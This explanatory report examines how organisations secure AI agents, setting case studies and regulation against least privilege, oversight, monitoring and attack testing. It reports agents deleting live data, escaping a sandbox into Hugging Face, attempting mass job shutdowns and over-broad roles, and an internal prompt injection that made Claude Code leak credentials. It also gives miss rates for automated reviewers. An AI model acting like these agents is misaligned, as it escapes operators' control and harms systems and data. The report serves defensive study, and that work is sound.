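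On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and the AI tool to compromise the machines of the first engineer and a third engineer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the first engineer's machine held a token that could start new programs on Binance's servers. Nine days later, the attackers used his stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes, they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and they then took other currencies.

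Binance apologised and said the theft should not have happened. It rebuilt the wallet system, the AI tool and the tool's access controls, revoked engineers' credentials and tokens, and improved its detection of unusual behaviour. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the AI tool was the only new element. He described the other steps, including an overly broad deployment permission, as conventional. If he is right, better control of the AI tool might have blocked this route, but the token would still have been useful to anyone who reached the engineer's computer another way.

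Least privilege therefore seems to have failed at both the AI tool and the token. The coverage doesn't establish whether the tool was a confused deputy or only passed on access that the second engineer already had. Monitoring worked in June, but it didn't stop the attackers in the nine days between their use of the AI tool and the theft. Once the transfers started, an alarm that relied on a person to respond would probably have come too late. A cap on transfers, or a hold on large ones until someone approved them, would not have depended on a quick reaction.

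Most of the steps that limited the loss came afterwards. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, announced that the exchange had suspended deposits and withdrawals and would cover all losses. By 3 November, Binance reported that about $2.85 billion, roughly 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted. A company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer might not recover as much.

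### Three actions stopped at Anthropic

Organisations seldom describe the harm they avoided, but Anthropic has published three examples from its staff's use of Claude Code in which auto mode's reviewer blocked an action before it ran.

In one incident, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent late in a long session tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

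These actions resemble the incidents. The failed upload led to a riskier substitute, much as the unsolved test questions led OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The mass shutdown would have destroyed running work, as the Replit agent destroyed live data. The billing request would have created a role with overly broad access, like the one Amazon blames for its outage.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions got past the reviewer in the same period. At the 17% miss rate it measured on real overreach in March, about one would get through for every five stopped, though later improvements may have lowered that rate. The damage the three actions would have done is also uncertain, because another control might have stopped them or staff might have reversed them.

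The examples are better evidence that a reviewer can make up for overly broad permissions. If the second agent had lacked permission to shut down other people's jobs, a model would not have needed to recognise the danger.

### The incidents set against the four principles

| Case | Least privilege | Human oversight | Monitoring | Attack testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Failed: the agent could delete live data | Failed: the rule to show changes first was only an instruction | Not reported | Not relevant: no attacker |
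| Amazon, December 2025 | Failed: the role allowed too much | Reportedly absent; Amazon later added peer review | Not reported | Not relevant: no attacker |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Failed: a shared service could reach the internet | Failed: early warnings didn't reach those in charge | Largely absent: reasoning monitors weren't running, and another alert came late | Failed: tests of the sandbox missed unknown flaws |
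| Binance, October 2026 | Apparently failed: the AI tool and a token gave wide access | Not reported | Worked in June, failed in October | Not reported |
| Anthropic's three near misses, 2026 | Loose: the agents could attempt all three actions | After each block, the agent found a safer route or checked with its user | Worked: the reviewer blocked them | Not relevant: no attacker |

The least-privilege column is full partly because of how people analyse incidents. An agent that deletes a database must have had the access to do so, and anyone looking back can say that was too much. It is fairer to ask whether the job required that access. Replit's agent clearly didn't need it, and Amazon concedes that its engineer's role had more access than the job required. OpenAI's agents needed software packages but not internet access. For Binance, the judgement rests mainly on Segal, an outsider whose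 company sells security software.

None of the four incidents began with a prompt injection into a working agent, although OWASP ranks that risk first. This fits the low number of recorded cases, but a successful injection can go unnoticed or look like the agent's own mistake.

The table can't show how often any safeguard fails, because nobody has counted the deployments where nothing went wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 published incidents involved agents with broad permissions. If 90% of all agents have broad permissions, those agents are no more likely than others to cause an incident. If only half of all agents have them, those agents are nine times as likely as others to cause one. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but the one that succeeded received nearly all the attention.

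Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who finds out about it. Lemkin posted about his database on social media, insiders talked to the Financial Times about Amazon, and Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were involved. An invoice agent that entered a few wrong postal addresses would probably never appear in any collection of incidents.

Even deciding what counts as an AI incident can be difficult. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with a summary labelled as AI-generated, reports that the Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallet. The tools missed a flaw in how parts of the software interacted, and attackers stole more than $100 million. The same theft would not have counted as an AI incident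 if only human reviewers had missed the flaw.

A company can get better figures from its own agent, since it knows how many tool calls were harmless. The invoice agent makes about 500,000 calls a year, and staff could record every harmful action and near miss against that total. The count will be too low if people are afraid to report problems. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job-hunting on a company laptop to report it, and advises employers to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. A clerk who has approved a fraudulent bank account needs the same promise.

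## Which of these practices are required, and how many organisations follow them?

Replit and Amazon tightened their safeguards after their incidents, but no regulator ordered them to, as far as public accounts show. A company that wants to act before an incident can consult binding law, official guidance and voluntary frameworks, but only the law carries penalties.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The recruiter's CV-scoring system would probably count as high-risk, but the invoice agent probably wouldn't, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

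The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Its most relevant articles here are *Article 12* on logs, *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 15* on accuracy and security, and *Article 26* on the duties of deployers.

| Practice | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build in automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
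| Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and safely stop the system | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
| Monitoring | Make sure the logs are good enough for monitoring | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents |
| Security | Make the system resilient to errors and to outsiders who try to alter its use or output | Use the system according to the provider's instructions |
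| Least privilege | Not named | Not named |

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. For other systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant to risk and monitoring. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. This is an interpretation of the law, not a regulator's ruling. But a recruiter whose log shows only that someone accepted a score would struggle to prove anyone had checked it.

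Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A provider can warn reviewers about it, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles and how much time they get. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that a warning alone may do little.

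Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause model errors. Hidden instructions in a CV seem to fit that description, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. It sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no particular test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. A provider could meet its security duty by restricting a system's permissions, but the article doesn't specify a method. Least privilege is therefore mostly a matter of guidance, though other laws, such as those on personal data, may require a company to restrict access.

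Deployers will need evidence that they meet Article 26. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they can decide, when they must intervene, whom they alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also says many mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers the AI system in question.

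Six months is a short time to keep logs if an attacker is patient. The Binance attack began in June and ended in a theft on 29 October. If Binance had deleted each log entry after six months, investigators would have started to lose the earliest evidence one to two months after the theft.

If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, the institution meets the Act's monitoring duty by complying with those rules. It keeps the AI logs with its other regulated records.

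### Later dates and older systems

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for deployers' duties.

Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. Without the standards, companies had no agreed way to show that they complied. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying the four articles.

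The duties apply to a system already in use when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. A private recruiter that starts using a CV-scoring system in November 2027 might therefore avoid them for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Vendors often replace the models in AI agents, so whether the duties apply to agents already in use will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

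Providers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems, including systems that aren't high-risk. Before the July amendment weakened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. If the invoice agent's company is in the EU, it should therefore be training its accounts clerks now, even if it never has to meet the duties on logging or oversight.

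### The guidance from six agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls it the first coordinated guidance from several governments specifically on agent security.

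The agencies sort the risks into five kinds:

- **Privilege risks** come from excessive access and stolen identities, as with the purchasing agent whose broad permissions let an attacker approve payments.
- **Design and configuration risks** come from choices made at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions only when it starts.
- **Behaviour risks** include agents that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates, because installing them means restarting the system.
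- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents, tools and other systems. In the agencies' example, a small fault makes agents keep passing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true.
- **Accountability risks** arise when nobody can establish what caused an action. If several agents help to approve a payment and each has its own partial log, an investigator may not be able to tell which one made the mistake.

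The recommendations cover design, development, deployment and operation, and an appendix lists ordinary security measures that organisations should have in place before introducing agents. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. For example, the accounts department could ask suppliers to submit invoices through a web form with fixed fields, then use ordinary software to match most of them to purchase orders.

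None of this is binding. CISA (2026) describes the contents as recommendations, and the document's disclaimer says that it is not legal advice and that the agencies accept no liability for losses. The intended readers are in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes them more broadly as organisations considering developing or deploying agents. Forrester expects the advice to spread well beyond governments and infrastructure operators, though it is promoting its own framework for applying the advice.

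### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The strictest recommendation in the guidance is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out the invoice agent, because the supplier records contain bank details.

A company that keeps AI agents away from money, customers and personal data gives up much of the benefit of using them, because much of the work that takes up staff time involves at least one of the three. It could instead rely on graduated autonomy.

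The agencies' advice partly supports this alternative. They recommend "phased deployment with progressively increasing access and autonomy", starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, which implies that riskier ones may follow. They also require human approval for high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never used for such actions.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six authors, published interim guidance in August 2026 that also favours a sliding scale. According to a consultant's summary, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), an organisation should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, then strengthen the controls as autonomy rises. The centre plans to replace the interim guidance with a formal version.

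Practitioners quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *AI Agent Security* differ mainly over when to give agents riskier work and how burdensome the safeguards are. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at ZwillGen, advises companies to choose more restrained tasks, such as running security scans and proposing software patches, until safeguards improve, which he thinks might take a year. Joe McCarron of Skyflow, which sells data-protection software, warns that requiring full user approval can be unwieldy and make agents less useful. He objects to heavy approval requirements rather than to limiting agents to low-risk tasks, but a company that allows riskier work will need more approvals.

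Graduated deployment seems the better reading of the guidance as a whole, as long as the evidence for each extension is about the harm that matters. The literal limit makes more sense for a power grid or a hospital, where one mistake could injure people, and for any organisation that cannot measure how often its agent fails. The agencies want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

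### Voluntary frameworks

Singapore's model framework for agentic AI, the source of the four levels of human involvement, is also voluntary. It is more useful than the AI Act for everyday decisions, such as which actions need approval and what a reviewer should see. A company can adopt those parts alone.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards and guidance that many companies use. The six agencies refer readers to its AI Risk Management Framework and its Zero Trust Architecture, neither of which NIST wrote specifically for agents. Under zero trust, a system checks each request instead of trusting anything already inside the network, which fits well with checking an agent's permissions at every tool call. CAISI, which ran the tests of agent hijacking, is part of NIST, but nobody who deploys an agent is required to act on its findings.

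A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. The company that buys an invoice agent could require the vendor to provide separate identities for agents, exportable logs and a working stop control, whether or not the law requires them.

### What developers disclose

The best evidence on agent products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly at universities, recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers.

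They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%), compared with about 8% of entries on all other subjects. The table shows how many agents have public documentation of each safeguard.

| Documented safeguard | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
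| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Limits on tool permissions | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

These counts are probably lower than the true numbers, because a developer may have a safeguard without describing it publicly. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the products. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some of the products will also have changed since.

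Enterprise products had the widest gaps, with information missing for 66% of safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Enterprise vendors may share more with paying customers. However, seven of the 13 enterprise products described options for setting up guardrails but no sandbox or other containment, which leaves much of the work to the buyer. Some let the buyer stop all agents at once but not individual ones, so a company that wanted to halt a faulty invoice agent would have to halt all its other agents too.

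Approval can also depend on settings that a buyer may overlook. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run without it. The invoice agent also starts automatically, so an administrator using such a platform would have to check that its approval gates still worked.

### What organisations do

Good figures on the organisations that use agents are much scarcer. Staufer and colleagues cite a survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That could mean anything from one team's trial to a company-wide system. The figure does not measure safeguards, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

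The Cybersecurity Law Report cites a survey by the vendor Gravitee that covered incidents involving AI agents. According to Gravitee's chief product officer, 70% of respondents discovered incidents by looking back through records, not by live monitoring. The article doesn't give the sample size or the exact question, and Gravitee benefits if companies think their monitoring is inadequate.

Even if the figure is accurate, it has two different explanations. Suppose 100 companies had an incident and live monitoring caught it at 30 of them. If only 40 of the 100 had live monitoring, it worked 75% of the time, which would be a reason to buy it. If all 100 had it, it worked 30% of the time, which would be a reason to improve it. Neither calculation includes companies that had an incident and never noticed.

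Surveys of access controls can similarly miss some agents, because managers can describe only the agents they know about. Oren Michels, chief executive of the agent-security company Barndoor AI, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that staff who need to get their jobs done will start using agents before the IT department is involved. Suppose a company has registered ten agents, each with its own identity, while employees have connected another ten using their personal logins. Its manager could honestly answer that every agent has a separate identity when only half do. These surveys therefore probably overstate how many organisations follow least privilege.

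Companies can keep track of their AI agents with an inventory. The Cybersecurity Law Report recommends that it list each agent's owner, purpose, identity, data, tools and connections to other agents, and also how long the agent's privileges last and who approved them. Companies need both manual entries and software that looks for unregistered agents.

Better survey questions would ask for details that a company could give only if it had a working system, such as how many agents are in its inventory, when someone last reviewed their permissions, and how many alerts staff investigated last month. A company can answer yes to "Do you monitor your agents?" even if nobody reads the logs it keeps.

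### Who is responsible for which safeguard?

Four kinds of organisation usually have some control over an agent, and each lacks information that another has.

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and its resistance to attack | Which tools and data a customer will connect |
| Agent developer | The software around the model, the approval options and the stop control | The customer's internal rules, and why the model behaves as it does |
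| Cloud platform | The available identities, network limits and logs | Whether an agent's access suits its job |
| Deploying organisation | The task, the permissions, the reviewers and the response to alerts | How the model was trained and what will change in the next version |

One company may fill several of these roles. Staufer and colleagues note that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot's Breeze, by contrast, relies on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure the agents. If a Breeze agent sends the wrong message, the cause could be the model, HubSpot's software or the customer's settings, and none of the three companies can examine all of them.

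Nearly all the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a weakness in one model could affect many products. This dependence also makes some testing more efficient, since evaluators can concentrate on a few models.

The legal roles don't match these four parties exactly. A company that builds its own CV-scoring agent on another company's model, and puts it into service under its own name, is both the provider and the deployer. It then has to meet the design duties in Articles 12, 14 and 15 of the Act, although it didn't train the model. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The July amendment made breaches of this requirement punishable by fines.

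Responsibility also has to be clear inside the deploying organisation. The Cybersecurity Law Report suggests that security staff should approve identities, privileges and monitoring, business managers should confirm the agent's purpose and accept the risk, and lawyers should approve the use of regulated data. For the invoice agent, the accounts manager would accept the risk of a wrong payment. The administrator who grants the permissions shouldn't have to make that decision alone.

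Tool suppliers are easy to leave out of this division. In the index, 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Kumarasamy warns that a supplier can change what its server offers at any time, and that an agent will automatically start using the new tools before the company knows about them. If the supplier of the invoice agent's payment tool added a function overnight for releasing payments, the agent might be able to use it the next morning. The six agencies recommend allowing only approved tools and versions, so someone at the company has to be responsible for that list and check each update before the agent can use it.

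## Where do the four principles support one another, and where do they conflict?

Least privilege can reduce the work of human oversight and monitoring. Checking each new tool before an invoice agent can use it takes time, but nobody then has to approve or watch calls to tools the agent can't reach. The principles can also conflict. For example, a monitor that reads everything the agent does needs broader access than the agent has at any single step.

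### How one safeguard makes another easier

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* shows how a well-placed limit can reduce the number of actions people have to review. It describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files in its working folder and connect to approved servers without asking. The agent has to ask only to go beyond those limits. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The figure doesn't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any more carefully.

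Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a ready-made container in which Claude Code can run without anyone approving individual actions. The reasoning is that an agent needs less supervision if it can't do much damage.

Logs help an administrator set the limits. If three months of logs show that the invoice agent has never created a supplier, the administrator can probably remove its permission to do so, after asking the accounts manager whether the agent will need it at the end of the financial year. Refused requests in the same logs show where the limits are too tight.

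A single test can check several safeguards. When a tester makes the agent propose a false bank account in the test copy, the clerk should get an approval request and the log should record the right details. If the tester repeats this several times, an alert should reach someone who acts on it. A tester who checked only the supplier record could miss that alerts were going to a former employee.

Human reviewers also produce evidence for the other safeguards. Some of the 52 cases of overreach that Anthropic used to measure its automated reviewer came from employees who had refused an action. If those employees had approved everything by reflex, Anthropic would have had fewer cases to learn from. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor oversight today could be reinforced in later models, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

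### When tight limits create more requests

A limit can block an action outright or hold it until a person approves it. Blocking an action outright takes none of a reviewer's time, but some work may not get done. Limits that require approval save reviewers time only if most ordinary work falls inside them. If the administrator sets them too tightly, ordinary steps fall outside them and someone has to approve each one.

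Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Prompts meant to keep permissions narrow have also led many users to grant very broad ones, perhaps because they tire of the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run arbitrary code, which has nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

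Auto mode partly corrects this by ignoring the broadest of these rules while it is on. Another remedy is to let an agent start with little access and ask for more only when a task requires it. Surapani and colleagues point out that the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol supports this. When a tool refuses a request because the agent's permissions are too narrow, the agent can ask for the missing permission. This reduces unused access, but an agent with varied work could still send a person many permission requests.

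More precise permissions can remove the need for human approval. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, lets a user share a folder so that the agent can read and change files but not delete them. Nobody then has to review proposed deletions in that folder.

Anthropic also recommends matching the strength of isolation to how well the user can judge requests. Claude Code asks developers about shell commands because most can read them. Cowork's users often can't, so Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with fixed boundaries. An accounts clerk can judge whether a supplier has changed banks but probably not whether a command is safe. The company should therefore fix the invoice agent's technical limits in advance and send the clerk only questions about suppliers and payments.

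### What monitors and logs collect

Someone who broke into the invoice agent's monitor could read the supplier correspondence, the bank details and every approval record. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes a complete log a high-value target. The log may contain the agent's reasoning, details of its credentials, and personal data about people who never dealt with the agent. In the accounts department, those people could include a sole trader's family member named on a bank account.

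Surapani and colleagues list several remedies: redacting sensitive details, encrypting selected fields, restricting who can read the log and for what purpose, and controlling how long the company keeps it. They also describe selective capture, which keeps a full record of high-risk actions and a summary of the rest. About 400 of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily calls change something, so the company could record those in full and summarise the other 1,600. Each summary should still include the number of records returned, because otherwise a lookup that copied the whole supplier list would appear the same as any other.

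These remedies also make investigations harder. If the company redacts old account numbers, staff can't use the log to restore them. Encryption is better because an authorised person can still recover the numbers. Surapani and colleagues note that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to minimise personal data but doesn't specify the least they must record to account for what an autonomous system did.

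The log also contains data about staff. A manager can check whether the approval gate works by measuring how quickly each clerk approves requests and how many planted bad requests each one misses. The same figures let the manager monitor individual clerks, who may start rejecting sound requests to protect themselves. The company should tell clerks what it records, and it could use the results to adjust workloads rather than discipline people.

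Isolation can conflict with monitoring in another way. The virtual machine that contained Cowork's agent also blocked the software that monitors employees' computers for intrusions, and security teams asked why when their companies evaluated Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. It advises others who build isolated agents to raise the problem with security teams early.

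### Safeguards that people switch off

Safeguards that slow people down are hard to keep in place. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission prompts switched off, and Gusto, the payroll-software company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards switching them off too.

Automated checks cause much less delay than human ones. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a thorough check of an agent's authority could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds each, checks on all 2,000 of the invoice agent's daily calls would add less than seven minutes. A clerk who spent three minutes on each call would need 100 hours. The delay from automated checks matters more when an agent makes hundreds of calls while a user waits. The developer may be tempted to skip some checks or reuse old answers, but Surapani and colleagues warn that both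 shortcuts leave gaps an attacker can exploit.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. People who choose auto mode may already have been more productive, so the mode may explain only part of the difference.

An administrator can also stop users from switching a safeguard off. Anthropic's settings let an administrator fix the starting mode for a whole organisation, and the healthcare company Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. But locking the settings doesn't make the prompts less disruptive. If the approved agent interrupts people all day, some will probably use their personal logins to connect an unregistered agent, which the company's safeguards don't cover. It is better to remove prompts that catch few problems before locking the rest.

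### Tests that need real access

A realistic test needs an agent with live permissions, and that agent can do real damage if it escapes its sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

An isolated copy of the payment system with invented suppliers is still the best compromise. The test agent's credentials should work only in that copy, so that a mistake in the network settings doesn't give the agent access to the real system. Anthropic similarly recommends running unreviewed tools hosted by other companies on fake data first, somewhere a malicious tool can do little harm. These tools can also change after a customer has approved them.

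Test material can itself be dangerous. After an internal exercise, Anthropic's staff posted a successful malicious prompt in a company chat channel so that colleagues could discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the channel, so staff added a marker to the discussion that would let them notice if an agent picked it up. The accounts department's testers should therefore keep their fake invoices out of any mailbox or folder that a live agent reads.

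### Who approved it when a model did?

A company could describe auto mode as monitoring, because software watches the agent. Calling it human oversight because the software performs the approver's task would be misleading, since no person has made a decision about the action.

If the automated reviewer allows a payment to the wrong supplier, the company may struggle to work out who is responsible. The clerk never saw the payment, the administrator only switched the reviewer on, and the vendor doesn't know the company's suppliers. Many organisations seem to have this problem already. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the company Strata and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

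*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a control system that records every approval against a named person and then carries out exactly the action that person approved. It acknowledges that the system can't control how carefully that person thinks, but if someone approves by reflex, the record at least shows who it was.

Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that a digital signature can prove that someone's key authorised a task, but not that the person intended every action that followed. They also argue that a prompt that only asks "allow this action?" can turn the reviewer into a confused deputy, because the reviewer can't see who or what is using their authority. The request should therefore list the sources that influenced the action. For example, a clerk who can see that a new account number came from an e-mail knows that someone outside the company may have chosen it.

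When a model allows an action, the log should record the model's version, the rule it applied and the manager who accepted that rule. The manager is then responsible for choosing the rule and checking its error rate, which is fairer than holding them responsible for each of 2,000 calls.

Automated review can also leave people less able to take over. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Claude Code hands decisions back to a person after repeated blocks, when the case may be difficult and the person may not have been following the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and preserving their skills in the underlying job. For example,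 a clerk could process a few invoices by hand each week, though this would take up some of the time the agent saves.

### Do extra layers multiply protection?

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% only if their errors are independent, meaning that the second is just as likely to catch a harmful action the first missed as one the first caught.

In the study of 1,053 coding testers, each tester and Anthropic's automated reviewer judged the same dangerous command, so their decisions can be compared directly. Anthropic published how many commands the testers and the reviewer each blocked, and how many only one of the two blocked. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

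| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer alone caught 89.0% of the commands. If either the reviewer or the human tester could block a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

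Testers caught 13.6% of all the commands. If their errors had been independent of the automated reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only 6. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so some commands were probably hard for both people and the model to recognise.

Even so, the result was disappointing mainly because the testers caught so little overall. With fully independent errors, the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%. A second layer's independence matters little unless the layer is reasonably good on its own.

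A fresh reviewer who sees only four requests a day, each with a reason for concern, might do considerably better than the testers, because that person would have plenty of time and good cause for suspicion. If the reviewer caught half of what the automated reviewer missed, the combined rate would rise to 94.5%. But improvement isn't guaranteed, because the people in Yan's experiment who received only referred actions still approved nearly half of the overreach.

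If the automated reviewer chooses what to refer to a person, that person never sees the actions it wrongly allows and can only overturn its blocks, rightly or wrongly. Had the testers been able to overrule it and made the same choices, only the 137 commands that both blocked (13.0%) would have been stopped. To catch actions the reviewer wrongly allows, some requests have to reach a person by another route. For example, a fixed rule can send every change of bank details to a clerk, whatever the model concludes.

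Several layers can also fail together because they rely on the same false information. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. In 25 attempts with that prompt, Claude sent login credentials out of the company 24 times. The employee had already been deceived, and safeguards that compare an action with the user's wishes had no basis for blocking it, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file and network access could have stopped the attack.

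This is another reason to pair safeguards that use different evidence. A clerk's phone call to the supplier, for example, doesn't rely on the e-mail that persuaded the agent.

### How many requests can one person review?

Referring more of an agent's actions to a person should make the agent safer, as long as the person's judgement doesn't get worse as the reviews add up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when the reviewer gets tired.

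Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 safe, 52 that needed approval and 31 that the system should block. The set included many deliberately difficult cases. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the others. Actions at or above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, reliability is

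r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25 reviews, the reviewer's reliability is 100% at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action gets through if the software allows it automatically or the reviewer misses it. The table compares referring every action with referring the safest proportion of them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
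|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each level of reviewer capacity, referring about two thirds of the actions was safer than referring all of them. The additional requests were mostly lower-risk, and they used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. Before adding fatigue, Turan had calculated that the best policy was to refer almost everything, assuming that allowing a catastrophe is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The case for referring less therefore depends on the reviewer getting tired.

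This result comes from a model, as Turan emphasises, and no human reviewers took part. Reviewers in the formula get worse with each request, so it is not very surprising that more requests do harm beyond some point. The formula also leaves out breaks and starts with a perfect reviewer, although Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan therefore treats the failure rates as too low, if anything, and puts more weight on the shape of the curve.

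The two-thirds figure shouldn't guide a real deployment. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's set were dangerous (83 of 125), whereas perhaps one in 10,000 of the invoice agent's calls is harmful, so the best share for that agent is probably far smaller.

Turan's data also raise doubts about whether people would agree on which actions to refer. Three versions of a language model, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions. The pragmatic version called 87 safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company should expect its accounts manager and its administrator to draw up different lists of actions to refer.

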